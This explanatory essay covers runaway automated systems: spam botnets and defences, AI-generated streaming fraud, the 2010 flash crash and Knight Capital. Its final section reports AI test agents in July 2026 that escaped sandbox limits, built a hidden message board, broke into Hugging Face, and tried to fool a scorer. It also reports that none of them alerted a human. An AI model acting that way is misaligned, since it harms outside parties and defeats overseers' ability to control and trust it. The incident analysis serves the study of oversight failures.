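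Spammers don't publish their response rates, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured one by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that take orders from a criminal operator. Storm's orders passed through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. When an order to advertise an online pharmacy came through, they replaced the link with one to a harmless copy of the shop. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error page when they tried to pay. The researchers did not add to the spam the botnet was sending the public.

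| Stage, over 26 days in spring 2008 | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The 347,590,389 messages led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The orders totaled $2,731.88, an average of just under $100, and all but one were for male-enhancement products.

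At this rate, anyone who hired a spammer would have lost money. Sending 348 million messages at $80 per million would have cost almost $28,000, while the commission on the resulting orders, about half their price, would have been less than $1,400. Yet Storm kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were sending the spam for themselves, so their main expense was probably the wages of two or three good programmers. The owners of the infected computers unknowingly supplied the machines, electricity and internet connections.

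The researchers saw only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's machines. They estimated that the whole botnet would sell about $3.5 million worth of drugs a year if it sent pharmacy spam continuously. They warned strongly against applying their response rate to other spam. Chance alone could easily change a count of 28 by ten in either direction, and the researchers could not tell whether the 28 people would have completed their purchases. But the study supports the narrower conclusion that spam can be profitable at a response rate far too low for other advertisers, provided that somebody else pays for sending it.

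Digital Trends' *Why junk email is spam* puts spammers' revenue at about $200 million a year and the cost to American consumers and businesses at around $20 billion. If those figures are roughly right, spam costs other people about $100 for every dollar it earns. Spammers don't bear that cost, so it gives them no reason to stop.

The machines that send spam are also easy to replace. Many mail servers reject messages from addresses on shared blacklists, and 81 per cent of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Of those listed only after they began, half appeared within an hour and a half. But Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing it. About one message in 265,000 succeeded in the main postcard campaign, and the researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day.

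Other defences had similar results. Blacklists led spammers to send through thousands of strangers' computers instead of a few of their own. Filters that recognised repeated text led them to write software that made every message slightly different. If a filter stops 99 messages in every 100, a sender who pays almost nothing per message can make up for it by sending a hundred times as many. By 2008, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

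### McColo: four months of relief

Thousands of infected machines may depend on just a few computers for instructions. In 2008, many of those computers belonged to customers of McColo, a web-hosting company in northern California. As Bruce Schneier noted in *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm*, the machines there coordinated roughly three quarters of the world's spam. In November, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what it was hosting.

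Spam fell almost immediately. Spamhaus, an organisation that runs widely used blacklists, recorded about 60 per cent fewer attempts to deliver it. McColo later got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia, and the infected machines started sending again until Telia cut it off too. This was good evidence, of a kind Project Stormfury never had, that the disconnection had caused the drop.

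Other organisations reported declines of between 5 and 90 per cent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blacklists had removed most of it. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, found something similar at a British internet provider. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) shows the most striking change in mail sent to addresses that did not exist. The provider discarded up to 900,000 such messages on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Its customers would never have seen those messages. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so people noticed less improvement than the totals suggest.

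Spam volumes began rising again after two weeks, though they took longer to return to normal than the week or so that one industry expert had predicted. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that a single revived botnet was soon sending up to 48 per cent of the spam that one security company caught in its traps. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that Google's measurements showed spam back at its old level by the second half of March 2009, four months after the shutdown.

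If spam volume fell by 60 per cent and then recovered steadily over 120 days, the shutdown prevented about as much spam as spammers would normally have sent in 36 days. That was a large effect from disconnecting one company. But the spammers still had their infected machines, address lists and customers, and needed only a new place to put their control computers.

Ending an activity that people profit from therefore requires making it unprofitable, not just stopping a program. When Depew's program stopped, nobody had a reason to start another like it. After the McColo shutdown, spammers could earn as much as before by starting again, so defenders would have had to keep finding and disconnecting their new hosts. Conficker was nearly the reverse, since the program kept running after its operators had lost interest in it.

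### The banks behind the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues' *Click Trajectories* (2011) describes a search for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace than a hosting company. The researchers followed spam advertisements to the shops behind them, made more than a hundred purchases, and recorded which domain registrars, web hosts and banks each shop used. They found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* (2011) reports that three banks handled more than half the sales. One bank in Azerbaijan took the payments for over 60 per cent of the researchers' own purchases.

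A spammer can register a new domain name in minutes, but finding a bank that will accept card payments for counterfeit drugs takes much longer, and few banks are willing. Without one, a shop can't collect money from most of its customers. This makes payments a choke point, as advanced chips are in some proposals for controlling AI. The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard, or the banks that issue cards, refuse to settle payments to accounts known to serve spammers. Discover's *How to stop spammers* notes that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling payments, but that the idea raises concerns about civil liberties. Private companies with this power could also cut off the income of unpopular but lawful businesses.

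Some brand owners soon tried a version of this. They bought counterfeit goods from the shops to identify the banks, then complained to the card companies, which could penalise a bank that kept such a customer. Damon McCoy, one of the 15 researchers, and his colleagues reported the results in a 2012 study, *Priceless*. Banks closed many of the accounts, and several sellers of pirated software shut down or could no longer take card payments. Sellers of counterfeit drugs adapted better by moving to other banks and screening their customers to avoid test purchases, though the screening also lost them genuine orders.

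Closing these accounts did more lasting damage than disconnecting McColo because it reduced *m*, the profit on each sale, and replacing a bank was slow. But closing accounts affects only spammers who need a bank to take card payments. Fraudsters who steal passwords or persuade victims to send cryptocurrency do not. Criminals may be moving toward such methods. In Muncaster's *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (2026), the internet company Akamai reports that its detections of online scams doubled between July 2025 and June 2026, as criminals looked for more direct ways to get money from victims.

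### Tolerable but not gone

In 2025, more than thirty years after the green card advertisement, spam made up 44.99 per cent of the world's email, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), which counts scams, phishing and malicious software as spam. Kaspersky's figure for 2017 was 56 per cent, according to Bisson (2018).

Most people see little spam because filters remove it first. In the Storm study, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the test inboxes at Gmail and none reached those at Hotmail, though this was only one campaign. If 450 of every 1,000 messages are spam and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, the user finds about one spam message for every 1,200 legitimate ones, which is a minor nuisance. But filtering contains spam without stopping it at the source, so email providers have to keep paying for it, and inboxes would fill with spam again if they stopped.

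Filters also have to keep up with new kinds of spam. In Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), a regular test of email filters, some messages were hard to block because they contained nothing obviously malicious. They linked to pages that looked harmless to an automatic scanner and showed the fraud only after several redirects or a check on the visitor's browser.

Generative AI lets attackers write personalised phishing messages in large numbers with little effort, according to Kaspersky's spam expert Roman Dedenok. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and spending time on a convincing message to a single target. If he is right, *r* can rise while *c* stays close to zero, and campaigns that once lost money could become profitable.

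### AI-generated music at Deezer

AI has also made it easy to flood services that pay for content. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement from the music streaming service Deezer, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of all plays on the service, by people and machines. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the plays of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025.

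The fraud works because streaming services divide money among rights holders largely according to how often their tracks are played. A fraudster uploads music, has automated accounts play it, and collects the royalties. A million plays spread over ten thousand songs are harder to notice than a million plays of one song, and AI can produce that many songs for very little money. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of all plays and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only 0.3 per cent of the total. Most of the uploads would then have almost no human audience.

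Deezer (2025) reports receiving just over 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, about 34 per cent of uploads. By July 2026 the number was 90,000, and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that the share had passed 50 per cent in June. These figures imply that other uploads stayed at roughly 90,000 to 100,000 a day, so AI tracks account for nearly all the growth. The daily number of AI tracks was about the same in October as in July, but three months is too short to show that the growth has ended.

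Listeners can't filter out AI-generated songs themselves. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, people heard two AI songs and one by humans, and 97 per cent failed to tell which were AI-generated. Deezer therefore uses software to detect AI tracks. It labels them, keeps them out of its recommendations, and pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it removed more than 42 million tracks from its recommendations. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months.

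Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that month that "the battle is not lost", and RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports the company's claim that it filters out 99.9 per cent of AI-made music. At 90,000 tracks a day, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be 90. However, Deezer cannot easily count the tracks its detector misses. It also sells the detector to other companies, so it benefits if people believe that the problem is large and that its software works.

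Some AI music reaches real listeners. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. So Deezer can't treat all AI tracks as fraud, and it leaves them available to people who want them. Other services have been stricter, with Bandcamp banning AI-generated music and Tidal no longer paying for it.

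Deezer is in a stronger position than an email provider because it pays the royalties itself, so it can reduce a fraudster's profit to zero without a bank's help if it recognises the fraudulent plays. But its refusal to pay has not reduced uploads. One likely reason is that distributors send the same track to many streaming services at once, so including Deezer costs a fraudster almost nothing extra, and a track that earns nothing there can still make money elsewhere.

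## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

An exchange can stop trading on its own system instantly, whereas nobody can shut off all the world's spam at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, and the turning point came when one exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital had full control of the machines that were placing millions of unwanted trades, but took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million.

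### The flash crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and their prices usually move slightly before share prices do.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the flash crash together. Their final report is dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the final report's summary. Prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

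At 2:32 the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against further falls in the shares it owned. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In the firm's last sale of this size, when it placed some orders by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

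| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling, and high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, buy many of the first ones |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
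| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are below 1 per cent of their morning level, and the CME's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The 9 per cent rule created a feedback loop. Selling more when volume rises is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. But the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster.

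In a simple model of this loop, each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades, counting the first sale and every resale, and the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts a minute later. The loop's reproduction number *R* is therefore 0.09 × *m*, which exceeds 1 only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. With five trades per contract, *R* is 0.45. The selling then can't grow without limit, but the loop still multiplies the initial amount by 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8.

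A second loop drove the final seconds of the fall. Many traders leave *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the chief executive of the CME's parent company, describes one such chain. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points took the price to 1,060.25. That triggered other stop orders down to 1,059, where another order for 150 contracts took the price to 1,056. The price fell the last six points in about five milliseconds.

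The CME's Stop Logic software pauses trading if triggered stop orders would move the price beyond a set limit, which was six points for the E-mini. No trades take place during the pause, but traders can enter, change or cancel orders. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose about 40 points in the next three minutes.

### Shares that sold for a cent

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Trading firms' programs were set to pause automatically after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data. A pause like this protects a single firm, but around 2:45 many firms' programs paused together, which took most of the buyers out of the market. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few companies' shares.

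Investors' orders to sell at any available price then reached *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that dealers post only because they must quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening, but not those below the 60 per cent cutoff, so a seller who had lost 55 per cent got nothing back.

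The New York Stock Exchange had paused trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, according to Donohue. But other exchanges kept trading the stock, orders went there instead, and the price hit one cent at 2:47:54. The CME could pause all trading in the E-mini because it ran the only market for that contract.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the main programs malfunctioned. The selling program kept to its 9 per cent target, the stop orders sold when they should have, and the firms' safety pauses worked. Donohue said that no trader on the CME had reported a trade made in error. *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, which draws on detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. A firm could therefore have tested its own program thoroughly and still missed the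 danger, which came from the way many firms' programs reacted to one another.

### How much one order mattered

CME Group (2010), the exchange's parent company, objected to the joint report's emphasis on a single order. The order's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The program sold more than half of them while prices were rising.

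CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' figures support the last point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes after it. It sold about two and a half times as fast after the pause, yet the price rose, so the order alone could not crash a market that had enough buyers.

The small percentages are less persuasive, because the total includes every contract that high-frequency traders passed back and forth. The joint report separately counted investors who meant to keep their positions. Before the pause, these investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. Without Waddell & Reed's 35,000, they would have bought slightly more than they sold, if everyone else had acted the same. The regulators found only two other orders as large in the previous 12 months,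 though Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls this one "large but basically unremarkable".

Other researchers emphasise the links between markets. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences, normally buy E-minis when they are cheap and sell the matching shares, which spreads the pressure from a large seller across both markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen give what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices for the same shares diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares affected first also crashed first. These explanations are compatible with the regulators' account. The order's exact contribution to the crash will probably stay uncertain,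 because nobody can test what would have happened without it.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home. US prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders you plan to cancel in order to mislead other traders about how many people want to sell. They said his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports.

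Sarao originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He had spent four months in jail, and the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

His plea is good evidence that he spoofed but weak evidence that he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analysed the E-mini's order records to the millisecond. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, as they would with spoofing, but at prices far from the current one, and such orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. Aldrich and his colleagues judged the regulators' original explanation sufficient, though they could not rule out that some programs watched distant orders and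 withdrew because of them. Even then, they argued, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. Like Morris, he was guilty because of what he did deliberately, whether or not he intended what followed.

### Do circuit breakers work?

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987. In 2010 the thresholds were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index, but the 10 per cent threshold stopped applying by mid-afternoon each day. The Dow fell by just under 10 per cent in the flash crash, so no market-wide breaker halted trading.

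In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a large company's share price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading the shares for five minutes, so orders could no longer move to another exchange when one paused trading, as they had with Accenture. The exchanges later lowered the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500.

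The E-mini's recovery is the best-known evidence that pauses work. Its price fell until the pause and rose after it, while Accenture and other shares that traders could still sell elsewhere kept falling. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the reporting of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also changed at almost the same moment. The reports had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash.

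A pause in trading can interrupt a chain of stop orders and give buyers time to return, but it is less effective when investors have a lasting reason to sell. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

Critics also argue that an approaching halt can speed up selling. Investors who fear being unable to sell later try to sell before the price reaches the threshold, and their sales push it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China's stock markets introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January. Both times, prices fell to the second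 threshold within minutes of trading resuming, and regulators suspended the rule after four days.

This fits the magnet effect, but Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency. Researchers have trouble separating the magnet effect from other selling, because a market that reaches a threshold was already falling fast. The effect probably depends on how long the halt lasts and how far ahead people can see it coming. Being unable to trade for the rest of the day can be costly, but few investors would rush to sell before a five-second pause. On 6 May 2010, the price fell the last six points before the pause too quickly for anyone to try.

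Donohue raised a different concern about halts in single shares. If several large companies stop trading, nobody can calculate the value of an index exactly, and firms that use index products to limit their risk may withdraw from the market. Something similar happened on 24 August 2015, when circuit breakers for individual securities halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some of those funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

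Sudden crashes have continued since the reforms. One in 2013 followed a false report of explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, and another hit the British pound in October 2016. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* had concluded that the new rules should reduce such disruptions, but that another flash crash with a different trigger could still happen.

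### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how an old function in that program, Power Peg, started running again.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop trading once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

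In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

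Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the program and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

### The repair that spread the error

Once the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought some $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it mostly didn't own. Its trades also moved market prices. In 37 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10 per cent.

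Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the program sending the trades, so the program kept sending them. This was closer to Wiener's bottle factory, which kept producing because the signal to stop did not arrive, than to an error that feeds on itself, since the trades created no new customer orders.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They couldn't tell where it came from, because the account also collected positions from other sources. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not show the account's limits.

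The technology team looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new customer orders started it there too, and all eight servers were then faulty. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair, and it would have helped if the new code had been at fault. If the team had first disconnected the program from the market, the mistake would have cost almost nothing.

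Knight had no instructions telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. This one normally handled at least 1 per cent of all US share trading, so disconnecting it would have held up genuine customers' orders, which may have made staff hesitate. They noticed the problem almost at once and could act on Knight's own machines without asking anyone, but they spent their response time trying to work out what to switch off. The CME had decided in advance when to pause trading. Its Stop Logic system reacted to price movements, so nobody needed to know what was causing them, and a false alarm would have delayed traders by only a few seconds.

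An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone first having to diagnose the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The final position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second.

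### What the market-access rule required

The law already required such limits. The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and the main obligations took effect the following July. Brokers that trade directly on exchanges must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must also review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

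Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program failed. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

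Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm. The case shows that a firm can go through the required reviews and still lack the most important control. One failure can't show how well the rule works, because orders that a broker's controls block in time rarely make the news.

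The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* draws lessons for other brokers, including the use of controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, which stopped when their losses or profits passed a limit, but it had none for the program that sent its customers' orders.

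## AI tests that reached outside systems in July 2026

An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May 2026, but the company did not begin the shutdown that ended it until 19 July. By then, AI agents that should have been working separately had set up a shared message board, reached the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, saw their problem within minutes but did not know what to switch off.

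### What OpenAI was testing

The break-in happened unintentionally while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so that it could choose suitable safeguards before releasing them. The company used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work.

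Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct internet access. Agents sometimes need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model's training had encouraged persistence and cooperation with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, also took part.

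Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

### Signs in May and June

On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left the first note in the package service, asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Others came across the notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

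By 26 May some agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information in the notes. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission. OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled an emergency in July.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

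This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The responders had already identified the right test and service, but they apparently lacked a rule that unauthorised communication between agents was reason enough to stop. OpenAI has since started writing one.

Training was making the problem worse through a feedback loop. A model in training receives a reward when it completes a task, which reinforces whatever it did to get there. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on.

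### A repair that left the cause in place

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Rebuilding it also unintentionally erased the message board. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

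Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuild. By 16:01 that day, they had started a new message board, using a different feature of the same service.

The responders had treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, and the repair was sensible for that purpose. But it closed only one of the service's holes. Part of the research model's training had also taken place while the old message board and the route to the internet were available, so the model had learned to look for such things, and deleting the messages could not remove that tendency from its weights.

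### From a request for help to 700 attackers

Much of what outsiders know about the following days comes from an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help at about 23:00 on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

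OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which did not copy themselves. The number using the message board rose as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, though most agents never used the board. The process therefore depended on new agents from OpenAI, and the company could have stopped launching them if it had known it needed to.

Stopping a single agent would have achieved little, because messages remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped. The agent that had asked for help was running out of its computing budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

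On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The group gained administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters (groups of linked computers) less than 13 hours after the first agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine.

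Most of the attack ended on 12 and 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, but they think something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI says it did not yet know at that point that its agents were attacking anyone.

### What the agents were after

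OpenAI (2026) first announced, on 21 July, that the agents had been looking for the solutions to their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

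OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators reconstructed these motives from the text that the models generate as they work through a problem. They took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI system label every reason that appeared in each agent's text:

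| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or computers for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
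| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the order of the reasons is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The same text shows that many agents had identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote that the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. One robot overrules another in much the same way in McCone's prompt tornado. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under the group's direction.

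No agent told a human. The investigators searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had and found between three and six agents that had considered it. One noted that there was no user to notify. Andy Sudduth, by contrast, had a mailing list for his warning about the Morris worm, although the warning arrived too late. Giving test agents an obvious way to report a problem would take little effort, but these transcripts give little reason to expect that many would use it.

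### Two companies, one break-in

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it used AI to sort through its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, but the commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

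Although the attack took place over a weekend, Hugging Face contained it by cutting off the attackers about two days after they first took confidential data. It could not shut down the agents themselves, because it did not know whose they were or which model they ran on. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found during its own investigation. OpenAI learned that it was the source of the break-in when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked those credentials because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

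### How long it took to stop

The alert that finally led to a shutdown was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | First runs stopped, 19 July | 68 days |
| Internal team notices the message board, about 26 May | First runs stopped | About 54 days |
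| Alert that staff judged did not require a stop, 27 June | First runs stopped | 22 days |
| First confidential data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | First runs stopped | 8 days 13 hours |
| Alert, 19 July | First runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
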